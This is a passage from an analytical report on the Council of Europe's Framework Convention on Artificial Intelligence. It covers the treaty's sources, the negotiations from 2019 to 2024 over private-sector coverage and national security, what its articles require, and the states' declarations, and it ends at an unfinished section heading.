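- UNESCO's members wanted protection for whistle-blowers. The explanatory report mentions this only as an option.
- They made the environment one of their four values. The convention mentions it in the preamble, and in Article 19 as a subject for public consultation.
- They gave the most technologically advanced countries a responsibility of solidarity with the least advanced.

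The committee's December 2023 draft still had an article on whistle-blowers and another on health and the environment, so at least some delegations wanted them. UNESCO's last two principles, on public awareness and wide participation, have counterparts in Articles 20 and 19 respectively.

### The sources that the drafters list

Paragraph 7 of the Council of Europe's explanatory report lists texts that the negotiators took into account. Three of the seven entries are the Council's own: the ministers' declaration of 13 February 2019 on manipulation by algorithms, their recommendation of 8 April 2020 on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems, and a group of resolutions and recommendations by the Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together members of national parliaments. The other four are the OECD recommendation, the UNESCO recommendation, the G7's guiding principles and code of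 conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the EU's AI Act.

Paragraph 8 adds the political declarations that inspired the negotiations: the declaration from the Council of Europe's summit in Reykjavík in May 2023, the G7 leaders' statements on AI from late 2023, and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023. Neither list includes the G20 principles.

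A text's presence on these lists shows that the negotiators knew it, but not what they took from it. In the explanatory report's commentary on Articles 1 to 15, the drafters credit the OECD with the definition and the lifecycle stages, but they do not trace any particular phrase to UNESCO. Some of the listed texts came too late to explain why the talks began. The committee had a draft treaty in June 2022, well over a year before the Bletchley summit and the G7 code.

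### The Council of Europe's own texts

The convention's preamble suggests a different origin for the treaty. It names the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, the Council's 1981 convention on personal data and several United Nations treaties. It does not name the OECD or UNESCO, and refers only to "relevant efforts" by other organisations.

The convention's most useful addition to the OECD principles, Article 14 on remedies, came from older human rights treaties. According to the explanatory report, its legal terms follow Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights and similar provisions in a United Nations covenant and the American Convention on Human Rights.

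Article 11 relies on existing data protection law, and the drafters' first example is the updated version of the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention. That updated convention applies to companies as well as public bodies, and countries outside Europe can join it. The drafters also based the AI convention's exclusion of national defence on the Council's founding statute.

The Council's texts on AI and algorithms are closer to the convention in subject. The February 2019 declaration, which came before the OECD principles, addressed manipulation, as does the convention. Article 5 protects people's ability to form opinions freely, and the drafters included autonomy in Article 7 partly because AI systems can imitate and manipulate. Neither the 2019 nor the 2023 version of the OECD recommendation mentioned manipulation. The Council's 2020 recommendation may also have supplied the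 term "algorithmic system", which the committee used in its 2023 drafts until the OECD definition replaced it. These similarities of theme and vocabulary are weaker evidence than a copied sentence would be.

The Parliamentary Assembly's texts of 2020 covered democratic governance, discrimination, policing, health care, work, self-driving vehicles and brain-computer interfaces. The Assembly endorsed core ethical principles for AI, much as the OECD had done, but it also called for a legally binding instrument.

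The treaty also drew directly on the Council's preparatory work. CAHAI, the committee that studied the case for a treaty from 2019 to 2021, based its final paper on the Council's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The ministers then told the negotiating committee, CAI, to base the convention on the same standards. According to the Council of Europe (2023), the CAI chair explained that what CAHAI learned went into the first drafts.

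### Vocabulary and cause

The OECD and the Council of Europe now share a vocabulary, so officials in Tokyo and Strasbourg can discuss a rule without first arguing over whether a given program counts as AI. The shared vocabulary may also have made the convention easier for countries outside Europe to accept. Of the eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiations, all but the Holy See and Uruguay had signed up to the OECD recommendation.

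The matching wording is much weaker evidence that the OECD text caused the treaty. The definition, which is the best evidence, dates from sixteen months after the committee's first draft, so it cannot explain the decision to negotiate. The OECD's original 2019 principles are early enough and, like them, the June 2022 draft describes AI as a "machine-based system" that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions. But that wording again concerns how to describe the technology, not whether to have a treaty about it.

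The OECD and the Council of Europe could both have taken dignity, equality and privacy from older law. The OECD recommendation, the UNESCO recommendation and the convention all cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, so their wording could be similar even if none of them was copied from another.

Without the OECD principles, the convention would probably define AI differently, but its articles on equality, privacy and remedies would read much the same. The OECD recommends that governments cooperate, support technical standards and measure their progress, but unlike the Parliamentary Assembly in 2020, its recommendation does not call for a treaty.

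## How the convention was negotiated, 2019 to 2024

The Council of Europe began considering a treaty before anyone could know how well the OECD principles would work. On 11 September 2019, less than four months after the OECD adopted them, the Committee of Ministers set up CAHAI to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain.

The Council of Europe's *CAHAI* page lists the committee's participants as officials from the 47 states that were then members, observers from six other states, including the United States and Japan, and representatives of the OECD, UNESCO, the EU, companies, universities and campaign groups. Only member states could take decisions. Russia was still a member, and its representatives attended a meeting in July 2020, according to Global Government Forum's *Council of Europe starts work on legally-binding AI treaty* (2020). The Council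 expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, so Russian officials took part in the preparatory work but not in the negotiations.

### Why CAHAI wanted more than soft law

CAHAI made its case for a treaty in the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study*, which it adopted on 17 December 2020. CAHAI argued that existing human rights treaties already applied to AI, but that governments had agreed most of them before AI systems were in wide use, and it was often hard to tell what the treaties required in a particular case.

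Voluntary principles were not enough. Two consultants to CAHAI had reviewed 116 documents on ethical AI and found broad agreement on general principles but sharp disagreement on how to put them into practice. Transparency was the most common principle, yet it was unclear whether it meant publishing source code, letting auditors inspect the training data or something else.

CAHAI added that voluntary principles depend on the goodwill of those meant to follow them. Goodwill may be enough where a company and the people its system affects want the same thing, but where their interests conflict, CAHAI saw a particular risk that companies would use self-regulation to avoid binding rules. It also concluded that voluntary codes could not replace member states' duty to protect people under the European Convention on Human Rights.

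The study is some evidence that the earlier texts affected the decision to have a treaty. CAHAI cited the OECD recommendation, the G20 principles and UNESCO's draft as examples of governments recognising the problem but adopting only non-binding texts. It thought the principles that ethics guidelines had in common could be useful material for a treaty, and it saw the guidelines' lack of legal force as a reason to have one. But this was mostly a general argument about voluntary texts, and CAHAI could have made it from companies' codes of ethics alone. The Parliamentary Assembly had reached a similar view two months earlier. In a passage quoted by the Michael Dukakis Institute, its members warned that "soft-law instruments and self-regulation have proven so far not sufficient".

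Some people close to the work saw the principles and the treaty as successive steps. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) explained the study to a general audience, and Leslie sat on CAHAI's bureau, the small group that steered its work. In the foreword, the British peer Tim Clement-Jones described 2019 as the year countries signed up to principles and 2020 as the year people began to work out how to put them into practice. Hoxtell (2025) interviewed seven people for *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, the fullest account of the talks. One, a bureau member of the later negotiating committee, regarded non-binding frameworks as a useful foundation for other rules. These views do not prove that the treaty depended on the principles.

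CAHAI compared several legal forms:

- A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would have been the strongest statement of commitment, but it was a poor place for detailed duties, and the Court already had too many cases.
- An update of the Council's data protection or cybercrime treaty could have used existing networks of officials to monitor and enforce it. Neither treaty covered the whole problem.
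- A new convention with detailed obligations might have put states off joining, or held back useful research.
- A framework convention would be easier to join. In exchange, states would have wide discretion, and individuals could not rely on its principles until their own governments had legislated.
- Another non-binding text would be quick to write and easy to revise, but could not do the job alone.

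The study recommended a mix of binding and non-binding texts, centred on a convention or framework convention. CAHAI also warned that a state can vote for a treaty and never ratify it. Its other warning, which dominated the negotiations, was that a treaty without support from outside Europe could leave the world with conflicting sets of rules.

### The blueprint of December 2021

A public consultation in spring 2021 drew 260 responses. Respondents broadly supported a binding treaty but disagreed about whether it should regulate companies directly and how strong the monitoring should be.

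At its last meeting, which ended on 2 December 2021, CAHAI adopted the paper that became the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022). The paper described a more demanding treaty than the one governments eventually agreed on. That treaty would have given individuals some direct rights, including the right, in most cases, to have a human review a public body's AI-assisted decision. States would have sorted AI systems by risk and could have suspended or banned the worst uses. CAHAI also wanted governments to consider banning research and development for some systems.

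The paper clearly stated that the treaty should apply "irrespective of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". CAHAI left out national defence but postponed decisions on national security and dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. National security would cover, for example, an intelligence agency that uses AI to search phone records. *The Council of Europe's recommendation for a legal framework on AI* reports that Francesca Fanucci, of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, told Politico it was "particularly worrisome" to let states decide whether to include dual-use AI.

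CAHAI also advised the drafters to keep the treaty consistent with work at the OECD, UNESCO and the EU, whose work turned out to matter most.

### Who negotiated

A successor committee, CAI, took over in January 2022 and held its first plenary meeting that April. According to the Council of Europe, the ministers instructed it to write a framework convention that was "conducive to innovation" and "of a transversal character", meaning it should apply across all sectors. CAI had a first draft in June 2022, published a revised one in February 2023 and followed it with a fuller working draft in July.

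All 46 Council of Europe member states took part in the negotiations, as did the EU and eleven other states. Seven of the eleven were in the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay and Argentina), and the other four were Japan, Israel, Australia and the Holy See. Another 68 representatives of civil society and industry were observers, including Human Rights Watch, Access Now and the International Chamber of Commerce. CAI's terms of reference for 2024 and 2025, reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Framework Convention* (2024), give each member state one vote. The EU, the non-member states and the observers could send people to meetings but not vote.

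Although the Europeans could have overruled the United States on everything under the rules, they wanted it to sign, so it had a great deal of influence without a vote. Hoxtell found that the United States and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, dominated the talks.

### Waiting for the AI Act

The European Commission was not ready to negotiate in early 2022. It had no mandate from the EU's governments, and EU legislators were still working on the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed a year earlier. If the treaty had come first, it might have contradicted the Act or limited what legislators could put in it.

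Hoxtell's interviewees said that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they received a mandate in November 2022. Negotiations began in earnest only in spring 2023. In June, Euractiv's *From EU’s AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* (2023) reported that CAI had cancelled the September plenary at which it was due to endorse a final text, and that the timetable now matched the AI Act's. CAI finished on 14 March 2024, the day after the European Parliament adopted the Act. The interviewees' account of the Commission's motive is fairly secure, because one of those who gave it represented the Commission.

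The AI Act also made a weak treaty easier for the EU to accept. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies, but companies operating in the EU would have to obey the Act whatever the convention required, and EU officials expected that complying with the Act would satisfy the convention too. Hoxtell lists Germany, France, Spain and five other EU members that, like the Commission, cared more about wide participation than about an ambitious text.

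### Closing the drafting group

In January 2023 Euractiv reported that the United States had asked to restrict the drafting meetings to potential signatories, and that CAI had agreed. Observers could still attend plenary meetings, but these became rare. By June, CAI planned to hold only one more plenary before adoption, in late October, and four or five closed drafting meetings. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* reported that the excluded groups included outspoken opponents of facial recognition.

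Hoxtell reports that the drafting group's papers were confidential, so observers could not ask their own members for comments. CAI sent drafts to observers but gave them little time to respond. Campaigners often repeated their written comments aloud in plenary to make sure delegates had noticed them.

Euractiv reported that governments excluded civil society because they did not want the public to know their positions, especially as the United States had been trying from the first day to narrow the treaty. Officials told Hoxtell that closed meetings were quicker and let delegates speak candidly after a series of leaks. Both accounts may well be true, since delegates who want to speak candidly in private often hold positions they would rather not defend in public. The Commission at first favoured open drafting, but gave way when the United Kingdom and some EU members sided with the United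 States. Hoxtell judged that the exclusion went against CAI's terms of reference, which called for meaningful participation by civil society.

Company representatives also lost their access but seem to have minded less. Their attendance at plenaries fell considerably after the July 2023 draft, because they could see that the treaty would not place new duties on them directly. They mainly asked for consistency with the AI Act and the OECD principles, including a definition of AI in line with the OECD's. This is one of the few recorded cases of participants relying on the earlier soft law during the talks, although they were observers without a vote and the issue divided governments much less than the treaty's scope did.

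### Whether to cover private companies

CAHAI's blueprint would have applied to both public bodies and private companies. The United States insisted that binding rules should apply only to public bodies and contractors acting for them. If a tax office and a supermarket chain used the same AI system to screen job applicants, the US position would have exempted the supermarket chain.

At a plenary around the start of June 2023, the American delegation proposed that the convention cover public bodies and that each state choose whether to extend it to companies. Negotiators called this an opt-in. The Commission wanted companies covered by default. The dispute was still unresolved on 18 December, when the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft with three competing options. The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024) contains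 the final version, which CAI settled on in March 2024.

| Text | What a state would owe in respect of private companies |
|---|---|
| CAHAI paper, December 2021 | The same as for public bodies |
| US proposal, mid-2023 | Nothing, unless it chose to "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply" |
| Draft of December 2023, option A | The same as for public bodies |
| Option B | It "undertakes to take appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention" |
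| Option C | It "undertakes to take steps to address progressively risks and impacts" |
| Draft of March 2024 | It "shall address risks and impacts" and must declare how |

The American argument was about legal authority. President Biden could direct federal agencies and their contractors under existing law, but Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI companies, and his negotiators did not want to get ahead of it. A government participant told Hoxtell that the opt-in was the only model under which the United States could sign. Euractiv pointed out that an opt-in would also spare a government the embarrassment of openly exempting its companies, since states usually join a treaty as a whole and then list their exceptions in public.

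The Commission argued that AI could threaten human rights whoever used it, and that a treaty for the public sector alone would be too limited. It also wanted the treaty to match the AI Act, which regulates both the public and private sectors. But the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) noted that European governments had a reason to compromise, because they wanted the support of the United States, home to the leading AI companies.

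The documents do not establish why the United States made its proposal. The legal difficulty it cited was real, but a government that only wanted to shield its technology companies from international rules could have proposed the same text and given the same reason. Euractiv had seen the American proposal and quoted it, which is good evidence of what the delegation asked for but not of its motive. Euractiv also reported that the Council of Europe's secretariat indulged the idea partly in the hope of American money for outreach, but this claim is weaker because it rests on a single anonymous source.

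The talks came close to failing. Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* reported that the Commission was preparing to oppose the American plan, and the plenary of 23–26 January 2024 ended in stalemate. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had joined the United States in threatening not to sign. Only the United Kingdom among them had a vote. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* reported that the Commission offered an opt-out, under which companies would be covered unless a state exempted them. Either an opt-in or an opt-out could leave the supermarket uncovered, but under an opt-out its government would have to exempt it openly. When diplomats met for the last round in March, CADE's *Tensions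 rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* still described the treaty as close to collapse.

Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in prevailed, which is right in the sense that no state has to apply the convention's principles to private companies that are not acting for a public body. But the final text is stricter than the original American proposal, under which a state that made no declaration had no obligations regarding private companies. Every Party must now address the risks from companies and declare how it will do so, a requirement that Hoxtell credits to the Commission. The final text also drops the word "progressively", which would have let states take their time. Hoxtell also credits the EU with bringing government contractors into the treaty, but this is doubtful because the American proposal already covered AI that others used on a state's behalf.

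The United States had accepted the OECD recommendation in 2019, whose principles are meant for companies as well as governments, but it would not accept the same coverage in a binding text. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to turn AI companies' voluntary promises into a treaty, because governments weakened the obligations on companies when they moved from soft law to hard law.

### National security

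On national security the two sides changed places. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, and the EU did not.

Two of Hoxtell's interviewees, a government participant and a civil society representative, gave two American reasons for including national security. The convention would be open to countries around the world, and duties on security agencies would keep out governments, such as China's, that were unwilling to accept them. American officials also thought that states which respect human rights should not exempt themselves on security grounds. The EU's position came from the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had exempted military uses but not national security as such, and member states objected because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to them. They won a wider exemption in the Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include national security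 in the convention.

The December draft does not attribute its options to any country, so the evidence for the American position comes from interviews held in the summer of 2025, more than a year after the talks ended. Officials may remember their own motives too favorably, but a campaigner with less reason to flatter the United States gave a similar account.

That draft contained four versions of the exemption. Three covered only "essential" national security interests, and applied only "if such activities are conducted in a manner consistent with applicable international law". The other protected whatever measures a state "determines are necessary" for its security, consistent with its obligations under international law.

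The March 2024 text drops the word "essential" and now exempts activities "related to" the protection of national security interests. The most important change is that "with the understanding that" replaces "if". Under the "if" wording, the convention would have applied to an intelligence agency that used AI to spy on journalists in breach of human rights law. The new wording reads more like an assumption that agencies will behave lawfully, and it is less clear what follows if they do not.

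According to Hoxtell, campaigners counted the reference to international law as a victory. It was stronger than an exemption that did not mention international law, but weaker than most of the options under consideration three months earlier.

### Research

Negotiators argued much less about research, although it matters more for frontier risk. Civil society groups wanted duties to start at the earliest stage of development, so that nobody could build a harmful system without scrutiny. Officials feared that this would stifle innovation, and argued that the risks to human rights arise when people use a system. The December draft included a proposal to put research explicitly within the treaty's scope, but the final text largely excludes it.

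Hoxtell treats this as a smaller dispute than the other two. If so, governments argued little before dropping CAHAI's idea of possible bans on dangerous research, which suggests that few of them wanted binding rules on how companies develop AI.

### Criticism, replies and adoption

Criticism grew as the talks ended. On 11 March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, raised concerns about the treaty's scope, clarity and lack of clear prohibitions, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The EU's delegation included representatives of the watchdog. Dozens of campaign groups had signed a letter, in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, asking states to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence.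 AlgorithmWatch, one of the signatories, argued that leaving companies out would "send a dangerous signal".

Under the Council of Europe's rules, the Parliamentary Assembly must give an opinion on a treaty before the ministers adopt it. The ministers' deputies agreed on 20 March to send the Assembly the text. In April the Assembly unanimously approved an opinion that called the separate treatment of the private sector "a significant loophole". Assembly members urged every Council of Europe state to apply the convention fully to companies when it ratified. They also acknowledged that the drafters had needed to accommodate different legal systems, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

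The negotiators mainly replied that a strict treaty would have had fewer members. CAI's chair, the Swiss official Thomas Schneider, argued that AI rules had to be binding but flexible enough for states to fit them to their own legal systems. Other participants told Hoxtell that the opt-in could attract governments that were unwilling or politically unable to regulate their companies. Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*, also saw a trade-off between strict duties and wide membership. The negotiators' argument is reasonable, but it depends on whether the states that asked for flexibility ratify the convention.

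Marija Pejčinović Burić, the Secretary General, offered a different defence, saying that the text struck the right balance because governments, experts, industry and civil society had all contributed to it. Groups that CAI had shut out of the drafting could fairly object to that claim, but they did have some effect. Hoxtell credits them with the requirement in Article 16 to assess risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and with the explanatory report's language on environmental impact. A government participant agreed that their arguments had influenced negotiating positions.

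The foreign ministers adopted the convention in Strasbourg on 17 May 2024. They made no substantive change to the rules on companies or national security.

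## What the convention requires and what it leaves out

The convention places duties on the states that join it, and on the EU, but not on companies such as banks or AI developers. It also does not give individuals rights they could enforce directly in court, so any protection has to come through their own country's laws and public bodies. No country has to provide that protection until the convention enters into force.

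### What counts as carrying it out

Article 1 of the convention requires each Party to "adopt or maintain" appropriate measures to give effect to the other articles. Existing laws may be enough, and measures other than laws can also qualify. The examples in the Council of Europe's explanatory report include court decisions, official guidance, circulars and agreements that help an industry regulate itself. A ministry could therefore meet a binding duty by issuing a non-binding circular. This is in tension with CAHAI's argument that voluntary texts were not enough, although the Party would still be in breach if its circular failed to give effect to the convention.

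Measures must also reflect how severe and how likely the harm is. A city that uses AI to time its traffic lights can do less than a police force that uses it to pick out suspects. Each Party decides how much is enough, because the convention does not sort AI systems into levels of risk as the AI Act does. The committee's June 2022 draft contained such levels, but they were gone by January 2023. Stoyanova (2025) could not document why in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, because the negotiations were confidential.

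### Firm wording and loose wording

How easily a Party could breach an article depends largely on the verb.

| What a Party must do | Typical wording | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver something specific | "shall ensure", "shall establish or designate", "shall provide" | 15(1), safeguards for people whose rights AI significantly affects; 24, reporting; 26, national oversight |
| Have measures for a stated purpose | "shall adopt or maintain measures to ensure" | 4, human rights; 7, dignity and autonomy; 8, transparency and oversight; 9, accountability; 11, privacy; 14, remedies; 16(1), risk management |
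| Make an effort | "seek to ensure", "with a view to ensuring" | 5, democracy; 10, equality; 15(2), telling people they are dealing with AI; 16(3), dealing with harm; 19, public consultation |
| Encourage | "promote" | 12, reliability; 20, digital skills |
| Consider | "shall assess the need", "take due account" | 16(4), bans; 18, children and people with disabilities |
| Respond to an invitation | "is called upon to enable" | 13, controlled testing |

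Article 15 contains both kinds of wording. If an AI system significantly affects a refugee's asylum claim, the Party must ensure that the refugee has effective safeguards. But it need only "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are dealing with AI. The drafters expect that a chatbot on a government website would usually have to identify itself as AI. They make exceptions where the use of AI is obvious or a warning would defeat the purpose of using it, as in some police work. Stoyanova objects that people who never learn that AI was involved cannot challenge it.

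Articles 7 to 13 contain the convention's principles, and Article 6 lets each Party apply them in a way that suits its legal system. The drafters deliberately kept the principles general and put their examples in the explanatory report. Respect for dignity means not reducing people to "mere data points". Transparency could mean publishing a list of the factors a border agency's system uses. Under Article 10, Parties should try to overcome structural and historical inequalities as well as prevent unequal treatment of individuals. These examples may help a judge or an official but are not binding.

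The explanatory report is less helpful on how strict the duties are. The drafters describe the duty to bring national law into line with human rights as an obligation of result, which Stoyanova finds confusing. If the result is that nobody suffers harm, no state could achieve it, and human rights courts ask only whether the state knew of the risk and took reasonable steps. If it is merely that some regulation exists, a state has so much choice over the content that the label gives it little guidance. She infers that the drafters were unsure or could not agree how demanding the duties should be.

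### Old rights and new duties

The drafters probably avoided creating new human rights partly because the negotiating states had not all accepted the same ones. The United States, Canada and Japan, for example, are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. An AI treaty that created rights could have bound a government to rights it had declined to accept elsewhere.

Article 18 protects children and people with disabilities partly by reference to each Party's domestic law. The drafters explain that this accommodates any Party that has not ratified the UN conventions on those subjects. The United States has ratified neither convention. Article 14 requires remedies for human rights violations only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations", so people with the same complaint could be entitled to different remedies depending on which treaties their countries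 have joined.

The convention creates new duties to help people use the rights they already have. Its explanatory report refers to "specific new obligations" on remedies. For example, a woman already has the right not to suffer discrimination, but many countries have not previously required anyone to keep records of how an AI system works so that she can prove discrimination.

These record-keeping duties apply only to systems that could "significantly" affect human rights, and each Party decides which systems those are. Stoyanova criticises the threshold because human rights law generally requires a remedy for minor interferences too. But under Article 21 the convention cannot reduce existing rights, so someone with a minor complaint would keep their existing remedy and only miss the help that the new records might have given. Article 22 also lets Parties give more protection than the convention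 requires, and Article 17 forbids them to discriminate when implementing the convention.

### Managing risk and considering bans

Article 16 requires each Party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must ensure that the risks are recorded and that monitoring continues after a system goes into use. Where appropriate, they must also require tests before first use and after any significant change, and take account of the views of people whose rights may be affected.

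The Party can divide this work as it likes. A regulator could classify whole categories of system, or the organisations that build and use them could assess each system. A Party may also limit those organisations' duties to certain categories. The explanatory report mentions giving independent auditors access to a system only as something that testing "may include".

Article 16(4) creates a narrow duty to assess the need for a moratorium or ban. The drafters would reserve bans for unacceptable risks and suggest first checking whether a milder measure would work. They also want a review procedure that could lift a ban later. Because the paragraph covers only uses of AI, it does not require any government to consider stopping a company from training a dangerous model.

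Article 16 does not prescribe a method of assessing risk, but the Council of Europe has published one, the human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment (HUDERIA). According to the Council of Europe, CAI adopted the methodology on 28 November 2024, after the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had prepared a proposal. HUDERIA includes a Context-Based Risk Analysis (COBRA), which, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page, helps an organisation collect information about a system's design and the setting in which it will operate.

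A welfare agency that followed the HUDERIA method would first work out what its system does and whom it affects. It would then look for risk factors, consult claimants and others, assess the possible harms in detail and plan how to reduce them. The OECD, which lists HUDERIA in its policy database, notes that users must repeat the review as systems and their surroundings change. The Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* announced a two-day meeting in Strasbourg for 20 to 25 technical experts to give feedback on how practical the method is for people who build and deploy AI.

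HUDERIA contains the practical detail on risk assessment, but it has no legal effect. The Council of Europe states in the 2026 edition that HUDERIA is neither mandatory nor an aid to interpreting the convention. Parties may use all of it, part of it or another method, "provided that Parties fully meet their obligations", as quoted on ICT4Peace's *HUDERIA* page. An agency could ignore HUDERIA without putting its country in breach, and following every step would not prove that the country had complied.

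### What Article 3 leaves out

Article 3 limits the convention to AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also removes or weakens the convention's duties in four areas.

The national security exemption covers private contractors as well as intelligence agencies, on the assumption that agencies will obey international law. The drafters read it narrowly. If an intelligence agency and a transport authority use the same face-recognition system, the convention still covers the transport authority. It also covers ordinary police work, as long as national security is not at stake.

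In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, Babická and Giacomin, who both worked at the human rights organisation the International Commission of Jurists, fear that governments will apply the exemption too broadly. They note that the European Court of Human Rights usually examines whether a particular security measure is necessary and proportionate, whereas Article 3 exempts the whole field of national security. A journalist in Europe could still complain to that court about AI surveillance, but the convention would not have required her government to assess the system or keep the records that might support her case.

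The convention excludes national defence entirely. Article 3(4) does not repeat the expectation that governments will respect human rights, although other international law continues to apply. Babická and Giacomin object that military technology is often put to civilian use later. The convention could then apply to the civilian use, but would not have applied while the armed forces were developing the system.

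Babická and Giacomin object that the convention prevents an early check by excluding research on systems "not yet made available for use", so a developer could finish a system whose basic design violates human rights. The drafters answer that such a system would in principle have to comply once it became available, including in how its makers had designed it. That may be enough for a biased recruitment tool, which a company can withdraw and correct, but it is much less reassuring if the harm could happen before release.

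**Private companies.** Each Party chooses, in its declaration, whether to hold companies to the convention's principles or to address their risks in another way.

Federal states can also limit their duties. Under Articles 33 and 34, the United States could join on terms that fully bound its federal government but required it only to encourage California and the other states to act. The convention allows no other reservations.

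### Three declarations

The Dutch Treaty Database entry of 23 October 2026 contains declarations by Norway, Ukraine and the EU about private companies. Other signatories can wait until they ratify to make theirs.

Norway gave the simplest and strongest undertaking. When it signed in September 2024, it undertook to apply all the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI (Articles 4 to 22) to private companies. Babická and Giacomin urged other states to do the same.

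Ukraine chose the looser option in May 2025, declaring that it would take "other appropriate measures" without specifying any. The drafters say such measures may be administrative or voluntary, and that new legislation is not always necessary. This guidance hardly answers Babická and Giacomin's complaint that neither the convention nor the explanatory report clarifies what the phrase means. Ukraine's measures must still fit the convention's purpose, and it cannot use the declaration to escape its other human rights obligations.

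The EU made its declaration when it ratified in May 2026. Like Norway, it will apply Chapters II to VI to companies, but by implementing the AI Act. It adds that other EU laws may contribute. How the EU carries out the convention therefore depends on a law that its own legislators can change and have already changed. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

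The postponement does not put the EU in breach, because the convention is not yet in force. But if it entered into force before December 2027, the EU would have to show that its other laws filled the gap.

A Party can amend its declaration at any time. The drafters expect states that choose looser measures to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolves, but Article 3 does not prevent a government from moving from Norway's position to Ukraine's.

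### Who checks

Each Party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about AI in public bodies and private companies. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the governments and the EU. The Conference decides what form the reports take, discusses problems and can recommend how to interpret the convention. Its recommendations are not binding, though the drafters expect Parties to take them into account in good faith.

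The Conference of the Parties has no fixed timetable. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe calls a meeting when one is necessary, or when the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the Parties asks for one. The convention gives the Conference no power to inspect ministries or impose fines.

The convention also has no court of its own. If Japan thought Norway was failing to carry it out, the two would have to negotiate, perhaps with the help of the Conference of the Parties. Individuals cannot complain to the Conference, and the European Court of Human Rights would decide a complaint about AI under the European Convention on Human Rights, not under the AI convention. A government can also leave at about three months' notice without giving a reason.

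The national oversight bodies required by Article 26 must therefore do most of the checking. A Party can give the job to an existing body, such as a data protection authority. The body must be independent, but the drafters accept that it may be part of a government department. They require some distance from the executive and the legislature. Stoyanova notes that the drafters do not mention distance from companies, which may help to write the technical standards for their own products.

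Stoyanova also traces how the negotiators weakened this article. The June 2022 draft called for national supervisory authorities, with a procedure that could lead to a ban on a system. The final text requires only "mechanisms" to oversee compliance, and does not connect them to the articles on remedies. By contrast, the Council's updated data protection convention empowers supervisory authorities to issue decisions on violations and take part in legal proceedings, and allows them to impose penalties.

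### A welfare agency

Suppose a welfare agency uses AI to score claimants for fraud risk, and a caseworker stops a woman's payments because of her high score. The convention applies in full because the agency is a public authority. It would also apply if a contractor ran the system for the agency.

The Party should have had rules under which someone assessed and recorded the risks, including discrimination, before the agency began scoring people. If the system could significantly affect human rights, the Party should also make sure the woman has the information, safeguards and complaint procedure that Articles 14 and 15 require.

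Her case could still fail on the wording. Article 14 requires information sufficient to contest a decision only if AI made the decision or "substantially informed" it, and each Party defines that phrase. If the caseworker insisted that he would have stopped the payments anyway, the agency could argue that the score had not substantially informed his decision.

A Dutch case suggests that the AI convention might add little to existing legal protections but make systems easier to examine. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the government from using SyRI, a system that combined data from several agencies to flag people for possible fraud. The judges relied on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, so they did not need an AI treaty. Stoyanova cites the case as an example of national courts developing human rights law to deal with AI. But the government had not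 disclosed how SyRI calculated risk, which made the system hard to examine. The AI convention's duties on records and information address that problem directly.

### A bank

Suppose a private bank uses a similar model to decide who gets a loan and rejects a man with a steady income. He has no human right to a loan, so he would have to argue that the bank had discriminated against him or misused his data. How the convention protects him depends on his country's declaration about private companies.

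| Declaration | What the Party must do about the bank | What the man could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Apply Chapters II to VI | The same kinds of information, safeguards and complaint procedure as the welfare claimant |
| Ukraine | Take other appropriate measures | Whatever those measures provide, which might be a voluntary code |
| EU | Apply Chapters II to VI through the AI Act | The Act's protections for high-risk systems from December 2027, and other EU law before then |

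Norway's declaration does not bind the bank. Norway would have to make sure its own laws gave the man these protections, and he would rely on those laws.

A bank customer in Ukraine might be just as well protected if the government passed a strong law, but Ukraine has not promised to apply the convention's articles on remedies to his bank. A Party that disagreed with Ukraine's choice would have to argue that it did not fit the convention's general purpose, which is much harder than pointing to a missing complaint procedure.

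The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but the relevant duties do not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, the man would depend mainly on data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions about individuals. In a 2023 case involving the credit agency Schufa, which Stoyanova cites, the EU's top court held that an automated credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Data protection law would therefore give him some protection, but it does not contain all the tests and risk controls that the AI Act will require.

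### An unreleased model

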